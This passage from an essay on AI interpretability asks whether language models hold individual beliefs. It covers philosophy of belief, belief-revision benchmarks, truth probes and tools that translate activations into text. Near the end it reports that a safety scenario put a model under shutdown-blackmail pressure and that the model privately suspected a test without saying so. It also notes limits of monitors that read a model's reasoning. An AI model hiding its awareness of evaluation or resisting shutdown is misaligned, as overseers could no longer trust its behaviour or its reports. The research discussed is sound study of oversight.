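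Beliefs are useful for prediction in the same way. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. It is easy to predict that a person who sees a brick thrown at them will duck, but hopeless to work this out from the light reaching their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves. Dennett also imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but working out the best chess move is far quicker and will usually give the right answer.

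Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data. A picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a printing fault reverses nine of the dots, stating the rule and listing the exceptions at ten bits each takes about 90 bits plus the length of the rule. The pattern is therefore real, although the picture does not match it perfectly. If the fault instead gives every dot an even chance of being reversed, the pattern is gone because the rule no longer shortens the description.

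Describing people in terms of beliefs can be a good description even if they sometimes act out of character and the beliefs don't match any division inside them. Dennett contrasts his view with that of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs must also be visible as structures in the brain, like sentences written in an inner language. For Fodor, the pattern in behavior is a blurred version of a cleaner one inside. Dennett uses a picture made of dots to show that the sharpness can arise later. He starts with black dots that thin out gradually on either side of five centers, then repeatedly picks three neighboring dots and gives them all the majority color. This produces sharp edges that weren't in the original picture.

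Dennett and Paul Churchland suggest that language can make beliefs look more separate than they are. Words are discrete, so people have to report what they think in separate sentences, even if the underlying state has no such divisions. Chatbots do almost everything in words, so even a model with no separate beliefs would answer questions one sentence at a time. Dennett also accepts that two different sets of beliefs could describe someone equally well, which makes it harder to say that any one belief is really there.

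### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

Robert Stalnaker represents what a person believes by the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, that are compatible with everything the person believes. The person believes a proposition if it is true in every one of those worlds. Stalnaker gives the believer's surroundings a larger role in determining the content of beliefs than David Lewis does. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, he calls Lewis's approach the most developed version of the idea that this content comes from within the believer. Both, however, start from the whole state rather than from individual beliefs.

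A believer of this kind can change a single belief. Suppose a traveler believes that three towns on a road, Ashby, Benton and Corley, lie in that order from west to east. Of the six possible orders, only ABC fits this belief. A reliable local then says that Benton is west of Ashby, which is true in BAC, BCA and CBA. If the traveler prefers the order that reverses the fewest pairs of towns, they switch to BAC, which reverses one pair, while BCA reverses two and CBA reverses all three. The traveler still believes that Corley is east of both other towns. Only the belief about Ashby and Benton has changed, along with its consequences, such as which town is in the middle.

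To give up the old belief without replacing it, the traveler keeps ABC and adds BAC. The traveler then has no view about whether Ashby or Benton is further west, but still believes that Corley is east of both.

Some changes affect more of the traveler's beliefs. If the local says instead that Ashby is east of Corley, the traveler can't reverse that pair alone, because every order that does so also reverses another pair. BCA and CAB each reverse two pairs, the fewest possible, so the traveler keeps both as possibilities and no longer has a view about whether Benton is east or west of either town. Storing the beliefs as a list of sentences would not avoid this problem, since it comes from how towns can lie along a road.

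Aravanis discusses Mukesh Dalal's general method of this type, which ranks worlds by how many basic sentences would change truth value. Grove's theorem implies that a network could revise its beliefs rationally even if none of its weights belonged to any particular belief, provided that its behavior fit some ordering of worlds.

Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that a map could represent everything people believe. It is hard to see what feature of a map could correspond to a complicated denial, or to the belief that sugar would dissolve if put in this coffee. Denials are easier to represent with Stalnaker's sets of worlds. For example, the traveler can believe that Ashby is not the westernmost town by ruling out the two orders in which it is. The same approach can in principle represent beliefs about what would have happened, or about what other people believe, but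 it requires much richer worlds.

Margolis and Laurence also argue that, since a sentence can express that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles and nothing more, there must be a thought with exactly that content. This is a good argument about active judgments but a less persuasive one about standing beliefs, because someone can look at a map of California and then think only about the positions of those two cities.

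Contradictory beliefs are a more serious difficulty, as they are for AGM, because no possible world fits them all. Stalnaker and Lewis both responded by allowing a mind to have several consistent fragments that guide the person in different situations. A chatbot that accepts a claim in one conversation and rejects it in another might be fragmented in this way. But a fragment can represent many things at once, so dividing a mind into fragments is very different from dividing it into single beliefs.

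### One number for sixteen answers

If belief is a matter of patterns in behavior, one way to look for it in a language model is to see whether a few assumed beliefs predict many of its answers. Smolin and Wilder tested this in September 2026 with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. There were three domains, with 500 cases in each:

| Domain | What the model reads | What it judges |
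|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's profile | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | What one player has seen and heard so far | Whether another player is secretly a werewolf |
| Social science | A description of a survey experiment | Whether condition A gives a higher average result than condition B |

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the proposition was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. One of the 13 was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented that choice in three ways, with four versions of each. For example, in one version the instruction was to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening unnecessarily, and a third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and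 lost one otherwise. All three should lead to the same decision. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assigned each case a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" to decision j is then given by

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

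where aⱼ = 1 stands for "yes" and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the question but not on the case, and βⱼ must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together they set a threshold, where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ and the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If the threshold is 20% and βⱼ is 2, for example, the model says yes 16% of the time when z is 0.1 and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. Any probability that the model states should vary randomly around z. The equations also treat the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to explain everything they have in common.

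Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases and tested them on cases they had held back. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One measure of success was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers (R²). Less capable models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

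For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate even for a way of presenting the decision, or a whole domain, that was left out of the fitting. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of z. Weaker models were often less willing to act when the same decision was presented as a bet, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

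The restrictions on the equation matter because any behavior fits some set of beliefs and desires, if they are strange enough. Wilder makes this point in a blog post, and adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The study's test requires more than predictability, because one number has to guide many decisions roughly as a rational agent's belief would. The result is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief in the proposition.

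This is much weaker evidence about how many beliefs fit together. In one of the Werewolf games, for instance, two of the eight players are werewolves. The model is given Alex's view of the game. Alex is not a werewolf, and Kai has been eliminated and turned out to be innocent. The other six players' probabilities of being werewolves should therefore add up to 2. If Jamie turned out to be a werewolf, the probabilities for the remaining five should add up to 1. But the 16 questions were all about Jamie, so a model could answer them with perfect consistency while giving each of the six players a 90% chance of being a werewolf, or while failing to adjust the other probabilities after learning Jamie's role.

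Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case a second number, which did not improve the predictions. That suggests that the model's answers about Jamie depend on one quantity, but not that one quantity could cover its beliefs about everyone in the game. The study concerns judgments about information in the prompt, so it does not show how far beliefs stored in the weights are similarly consistent.

A further experiment makes it harder to say which system has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Different conversations with the same model tended to agree, but not completely. So the system that holds a belief may sometimes be the model together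 with the text it has just written.

Not everyone would accept a pattern of this kind as belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish behaving successfully from having inner states that meet the standards of rationality. A dictionary, for example, contains information but doesn't believe any of it. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state in a model trained only to predict text is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn such states into beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether the models' behavior is stable enough to count as acting on beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for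 beliefs, but reveal little about any desires of the model's own, because most of their questions told it what to aim for.

### Testing models against the postulates

A model can give consistent answers at one moment and still revise its beliefs badly. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests revision with 2,400 artificial scenarios in which a language model learns something new that may contradict what it has accepted. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, as the success and consistency postulates require. But they systematically violated inclusion, which limits what a believer may add, and "preservation", the benchmark's term for keeping unrelated beliefs stable.

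If a model violates inclusion, its behavior does not exactly fit any ordering of worlds, because inclusion holds for every such ordering. But the violation may sometimes be reasonable. Someone who knows that Tweety is a bird and then learns that it lives in Antarctica might guess that it is a penguin. If the scenario doesn't mention penguins, that guess violates inclusion, though it uses background knowledge sensibly. Losing unrelated beliefs is harder to excuse. It is compatible with AGM's postulates, as full meet revision shows, but it means that the model has a bad ordering or none at all.

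The models had more trouble with several changes in a row. They kept relying on information that had since been withdrawn, and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models over a series of revisions. Both came out in January 2025, nearly two years ago, and Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models are more consistent, so the failures may well be less severe in current models. But a model could be consistent about a single proposition, such as the one about Jamie, after each new piece of evidence and still handle the rest of the game badly.

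Aravanis applies the same theory to the training of small networks with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. Take the network that behaves like "x₁ and x₂", which accepts only the input 11. Suppose that training first makes it accept 10 as well, and then makes it reject 11:

| Stage | Inputs it accepts | Sentence it behaves like | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | x₁ and x₂ | |
| After one step | 11, 10 | x₁ | Gives up x₂ |
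| After two steps | 10 | x₁ and not x₂ | Adds not-x₂ |

Together, the two steps revise the network's beliefs by not-x₂, exactly as the Levi identity describes. The network keeps x₁ throughout, although the example does not require its weights to store x₁ separately.

In earlier work, Aravanis modeled training with full meet revision and contraction. The 2025 article replaces these with lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, which handle a series of changes much better. This improves the description of training but does not show that training is rational, because one contraction followed by one revision can lead from any consistent belief set to any other. Even a network that was learning nonsense would therefore fit some sequence of AGM operations. A more informative test would check whether the changes also follow a sensible ordering that someone could have specified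 in advance.

### What an engineer could act on

An engineer who has to correct a model's error about Schrems's date of birth might find this view unhelpful, because engineers can change weights but can't directly adjust a pattern in the model's behavior. A defender of the whole-system view could reply that a sailor can't take hold of a ship's center of gravity either, but can lower it by moving the ballast. People also change each other's beliefs all the time by providing evidence, without knowing anything about the brain.

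Dennett argues that patterns have effects. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to its readers would affect the size of the crowd more reliably than changing the color of the lettering. So researchers can test the effects of the beliefs the sign produces by experiment, without finding those beliefs in anyone's head.

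Evidence in the prompt is a language model's equivalent of a sign, but a lasting change requires more training. In the emoticon experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues, training worked better than editing by hand, but the target was a narrow habit in a small model. It remains unclear whether training can change a single fact in a large model as cleanly, and calling the belief a pattern doesn't answer that question.

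Removing a belief is harder than replacing it. With people, one can discredit the source, for example by explaining that a book about Cleopatra is a novel. A developer could train a chatbot to respond "I don't know" when asked for Schrems's birthday, but this might change only how it answers that question. On the whole-system view, the belief is gone only if the old date no longer affects anything else the chatbot does. To test this, the developer could ask the chatbot how old Schrems is, or offer it a series of bets on his year of birth. If its answers still favor the old date, it still has the belief and has only learned not to state it when asked for his birthday.

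This view gives an engineer a clear standard of success, but it doesn't indicate which weights to change or which training examples would be safe. Testing is also open-ended, because some untried question might still produce the old date. A method for finding the belief inside the network would help with both problems, even if the network can hold the belief without storing it in a separate part.

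### The case for explicit symbols

Soru (2026) reaches a very different conclusion in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, arguing that when a system stores knowledge as statistical associations between strings of text, its "beliefs cannot be isolated and updated individually". Soru says AI systems should instead organize what they know as explicit propositions, each with a stable identity and a probability. The proposition that a certain man likes Ferraris would be the same item whether the evidence for it was in Italian or in German. Logical relations between propositions would constrain their probabilities. For example, if A implies B, A can't be more probable than B.

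Soru illustrates the idea with a security camera that sees someone at the gate with a box at 10 p.m. The system has separate probabilities for a burglary, a delivery and a visit. With some invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing this if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1% | 20% | 0.0020 |
| Delivery | 10% | 90% | 0.0900 |
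| Visit | 5% | 10% | 0.0050 |

The probability of a burglary is its share of the total, 0.002/0.097, or about 2%. Now suppose the household has canceled its order, which lowers the initial probability of a delivery to 0.5%. The product for a delivery falls to 0.0045, and the probability of a burglary rises to about 17%. The system has changed one entry and recalculated everything that depends on it, and anyone can check afterwards which entry caused the change.

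This would be very useful to a regulator, and an explicit store of this kind clearly makes selective change easier. The argument that only such a store allows it is much weaker. Soru infers what a system can do from how it stores its knowledge, but the traveler on the road to Corley changes one belief without storing it separately. A language model could also take account of a canceled order mentioned in its prompt. An explicit store does not solve every problem, either. Soru proposes to get the initial probabilities partly from language models, and acknowledges that these vary with the model and the wording. They would need correcting before anyone could rely on them.

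Soru says a language model without an explicit store would refute the claim if it kept its probabilities coherent when someone paraphrased or translated the question, and applied them to every case that logically falls under them. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model comes fairly close to meeting one part of this test. It made nearly the same decisions when the same problem appeared as a threshold, a cost or a bet. They did not test translation, or whether a model's probabilities for logically related propositions are consistent with each other. Soru also accepts that the explicit framework could be inside the network, and that parts of one may already exist in a model's weights.

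## Can a single belief be read from a model's activations?

Before engineers can correct one belief in a model, they have to find out whether the model holds it. Asking the model is quick but unreliable, because its answer also depends on its instructions. When Feng and colleagues told a model to answer the opposite, its answers no longer indicated what it had read, but their propositional probes still worked. A truth probe is a simpler tool that estimates whether one complete statement is true from the activations the model produces for it.

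### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with a list of statements that they have labeled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run each statement through the model and usually record the residual stream at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. This gives one vector x per statement. They then fit a logistic classifier,

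p = s(w · x + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most true statements and close to 0 for most false ones. The language model's own weights stay the same.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. If "Paris is in France" produces (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is 0.92. If "Paris is in Japan" produces (−0.5, 1), the sum is −2 and p is 0.12. Researchers call w a truth direction because the further an activation extends along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

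A probe could do well on statements about cities by learning something about cities rather than about truth, so researchers test it on topics outside its training set. In *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Their probes were small neural networks, but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that the difference between simple true and false statements is often linear, so a single direction can capture much of it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier from 2024 reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. So a fairly small model has the relevant information less than halfway through its 32 layers.

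The probe can only read an active judgment. To learn about a standing belief, such as one about Schrems's birthday, researchers have to show the model a relevant statement and see how it responds.

### A probe without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (2022), uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for the two are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair is

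(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero only when the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but only 62% on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

A low loss does not guarantee that the probe has found truth. A probe that detects only the word "not" could give every plain statement 1 and every negated one 0, for a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to remove this cue by subtracting the average activation of each group of statements. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA-30B in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), and some probes could still tell the two groups apart. Their linear probes reached near-perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but were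 right only 53% to 56% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, since anyone can reverse the outputs of a probe that does worse.

The probe's outputs also don't measure the model's confidence, because training pushes them toward 0 or 1 however uncertain the model may be. A pair of outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair of 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

Probes trained with labels also performed poorly on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain statements using Azaria and Mitchell's method, then tested them on negated ones, and five out of six scored below chance. A probe that ignored "not" would score below chance because it would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, just as it does "The earth orbits the sun." Adding negated statements about companies to the training set did not solve the problem for negated statements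 about science.

### Four standards for a belief

In response to these failures, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein reason that true beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success. But researchers can label only settled claims, and on those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Accuracy is also an awkward standard when researchers are looking for a model's errors. If ChatGPT has a false belief about Schrems's date of birth, a perfect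 probe for truth would reject the date that ChatGPT believes, while a perfect probe for belief would accept it. Researchers can't tell the two kinds of probe apart by testing them only on statements that the model gets right.

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should be consistent with one another. If a probe gives "the cup is to the right of the dog" a high probability, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Its probabilities should also be consistent for combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. However, a set of falsehoods can also be coherent, so a direction that tracked what is true in a certain novel would pass the test.

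A representation is uniform if the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the researchers' convenience, since a model could track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Marks and Tegmark had already found some evidence for this possibility, since the truth direction for statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for their negations. Uniformity alone also doesn't prove belief, because a direction for how familiar a sentence sounds might work on every subject.

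The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation the way one relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting a model's activations for a statement from the "true" side to the "false" side and checking whether its verdict changed. Such a change is good evidence that the direction affects the verdict, but it would also occur if the direction only made the model more inclined to answer "true". A fuller test would require knowing what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but behave differently.

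Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to models that predict one token at a time, as chatbots do. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens in their own way. The results were:

| Standard | How they tested it | Result |
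|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering activations along the probe's direction | Reliably changed the models' behavior |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

The single heads gave especially encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

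This is better evidence than a high score on any one standard, because most directions that pass one test without representing a belief fail another. For instance, a direction for the word "not" is inaccurate, and a direction that the model ignores has no effect on its behavior. The moderate result for coherence matters most for belief revision. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 but "Paris is in France or Spain" only 0.6. A rational believer couldn't hold both probabilities, and it would be unclear what to remove along with the belief about France. The fault could lie with the probe or the model, and a test of coherence alone doesn't show which.

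### Typos, translation and unusual word order

If a probe detects a belief rather than the wording of a sentence, rewording the sentence should make little difference. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), using more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, they trained a new probe on each altered set. A low score therefore meant that true and false statements had become harder to tell apart, not only that a probe trained on the original statements used the wrong direction.

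Haller and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell on all four datasets as the statements became less like ordinary text, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Scores fell just as fast for questions that the model normally answered correctly.

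Translating the statements hurt the probes' performance more than the translations' perplexity would predict. This is evidence against the idea that the probes read beliefs in propositions, because such beliefs should not depend on the language. However, Haller and colleagues used machine translation, and a mistranslated statement may no longer be true. The effect of typos is weaker evidence that beliefs are fragile, because a person who can't make out a sentence can't judge whether it is true, whatever they believe.

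Negation, however, did not affect the scores of nonlinear probes for Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes, not the model's representations. A model's activations can evidently encode whether a negated statement is true, even if the direction found for statements without negation doesn't reveal it.

The effect of model size is puzzling. The slope of the decline was −0.07 for the nonlinear probe on Gemma-3 4B but −1.53 on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Yet when Haller and colleagues had the Llama models judge in words whether each statement was true, the larger models' performance declined slightly less. If Llama 3.1 70B still judges altered statements well, it has probably not lost the information. A larger model has longer activation vectors, so a probe has more weights to fit with the same number of examples,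 which may explain some of the difference.

### Opposite day

People's beliefs usually last from one moment to the next unless they learn something. Herrmann and Levinstein left stability over time out of their standards because nobody had good ways to measure it yet. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), which tested models only through their answers, found that a model can quickly abandon facts it had stated with perfect consistency when the context includes mildly distracting material. Facts that fit with the model's answers to closely related questions were more resistant. Repeating the same question is therefore a poor test of whether a belief is stable, and asking closely related questions is a better one.

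In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked for similar changes in the activations. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a linear probe to tell the factually right answer from the wrong one. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. If the right answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2, the question contributes 5. A negative total means the wrong answers scored higher overall than the right ones.

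Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The total soon turned negative, even for questions about basic science. The probe had apparently found a direction for the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find something that stayed the same in both.

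This second probe coped with opposite day but not with every conversation. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues replayed them as though it had. The probe still got general science questions right afterward, while its verdicts on questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

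| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The chakra questions are a clearer test than the questions about whether a chatbot is conscious, because chatbot consciousness is debated. The model went from answering most of the chakra questions correctly to answering all of them incorrectly. The conversation had provided no good evidence about chakras, although a change confined to one topic looks rather like belief revision.

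Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversals as role-play. In one test, the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, and the probe's output swung back and forth with the speaker. A person would be unlikely to change their beliefs at every turn of a debate, but an actor reading both parts would naturally switch positions. Stories had much less effect, and the probe's output hardly moved after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. So the direction seems to distinguish what the model treats as true from what it presents as fiction, but not from what its current character would say.

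Reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Steering activations in the same direction could also have opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation. This makes Mendozza and Søgaard's result on use harder to interpret, because a direction that reliably changes behavior in one setting may not do so in another. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not establish what caused the reversals. Still, because representations of general facts stayed stable, a probe may be fairly trustworthy on subjects the conversation has not touched, and least trustworthy on those the user and model have been discussing.

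### Judgments in progress

Models that reason at length before they answer pose another problem. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's final answers to multiple-choice questions from activations during their reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. Attention probes, which combine many tokens using learned weights, succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. So at a randomly chosen moment, the model's judgment may not be available in any one vector, even though the sequence as a whole contains it.

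Activations can also contain useful information about how likely something is. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the model, meaning that events they rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The result also held for two larger models. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training penalizes a probe for its own bad probabilities, so the probe may turn the information in the activations into a better estimate than the model ever makes. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes found what the models really thought.

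### Belief as a set of probabilities

Hidden Markov models avoid this ambiguity because researchers can calculate an ideal observer's "belief state", the probability it assigns to each hidden state. Most of the 40 processes in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the six language models' training data. Each model received 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") generated by a process, with no explanation.

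By about the 10,000th letter, the models' predictions had stopped improving. The researchers then took 5,000 later positions, trained linear probes on 1,000 of them and tested the probes on the rest. Probes trained to predict shuffled or random belief states failed almost completely, so the real probes did not fit well just because they had thousands of numbers to work with. A probe for one process worked well on similar processes and badly on dissimilar ones. Moving activations to an unrelated point within the part of the space that the probe had identified made the models' predictions much worse.

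These results are strong on accuracy and use, but they don't reveal a list of beliefs. Suppose a process has three hidden states, and after some letters the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of "the process is in state 1 or state 2" is

(1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.8

This is a linear readout, so if a linear probe can recover the three numbers from the activations, another linear probe can recover the 0.8. The model doesn't store its belief in "state 1 or 2" separately, although someone who trained only the second probe might think they had found where that belief is kept. The same three numbers also give the probability of "state 1 or 3", which is 0.7, and of "state 2 or 3", which is 0.5.

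Now suppose an engineer wants to lower the probability of "state 1 or 2" from 0.8 to 0.5. The probability of state 3 has to rise to 0.5, but that leaves open how to divide the other half between states 1 and 2:

| Rule | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | "State 1 or 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Keep the ratio of states 1 and 2 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.8125 |
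| Take the same amount from each | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Take everything from state 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

All three rules make the change the engineer wanted, but they give different probabilities to states 1 and 2. Keeping the ratio is the best choice if the engineer has learned nothing about whether state 1 is more likely than state 2. It is also what an ideal observer would do after seeing a symbol four times as likely in state 3 as in either of the others. (The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and dividing each by their total of 1.6 gives the second row of the table.) Taking the same amount from each is the smallest change if one measures straight-line distance, as engineers often do when they move an activation along a direction, so the smallest edit may not be the most rational one.

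The choice of rule plays the same role here as the priority ordering in AGM. A belief can also be identified even if the system has no separate state for it. For example, a system can believe "state 1 or 2" to a definite degree, and there can be a simple way to read that degree.

### Translating activations into text

A truth probe can check only the statements that someone thinks to test. Several newer tools produce words for whatever a model's activations contain. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at each layer would affect the model's output, then averages these estimates over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. It returns concepts that the model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which works mostly by leaving out groups of activations that gave poor results.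 It was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present this as an early result. A list of concepts, like the entries of a sparse autoencoder, doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning adjusts both to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Leaving something important out of the description makes the vector harder to rebuild, so training encourages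 the verbalizer to include it.

In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one scenario, Claude learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it refused to blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations called the situation a constructed scenario. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the method detected such suspicions more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly mentioned them in most evaluations.

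This comes closer to Chalmers's thought logging than a truth probe can. Nobody has to choose the proposition in advance, and a description can express an attitude, such as suspicion, along with the content. But individual sentences are much harder to verify. Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the vector, not directly for producing descriptions that are true or even readable. The copies could in principle start using certain phrases as a code, in which a false sentence helps the reconstructor as much as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of three Claude models became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings with other methods. This evidence supports the findings they checked more strongly than it supports any single unchecked sentence.

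The verbalizer is also a language model, so it would produce sentences whatever form the information in the activations took. If the activations held something like a map, the verbalizer might output the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy", which could be correct even if the model had no separate belief corresponding to it.

Anthropic, which developed the method, already relies on such tools to some extent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey considers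 translating activations into text a tractable problem, and Anthropic now uses this approach in some of the monitors for its deployed models. But the team does not yet think these tools are reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

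## Is there only one correct way to divide a network into beliefs?

Two methods may work equally well but divide the same network activity differently, so that one finds a particular belief and the other does not. That belief could then be an artifact of the first method.

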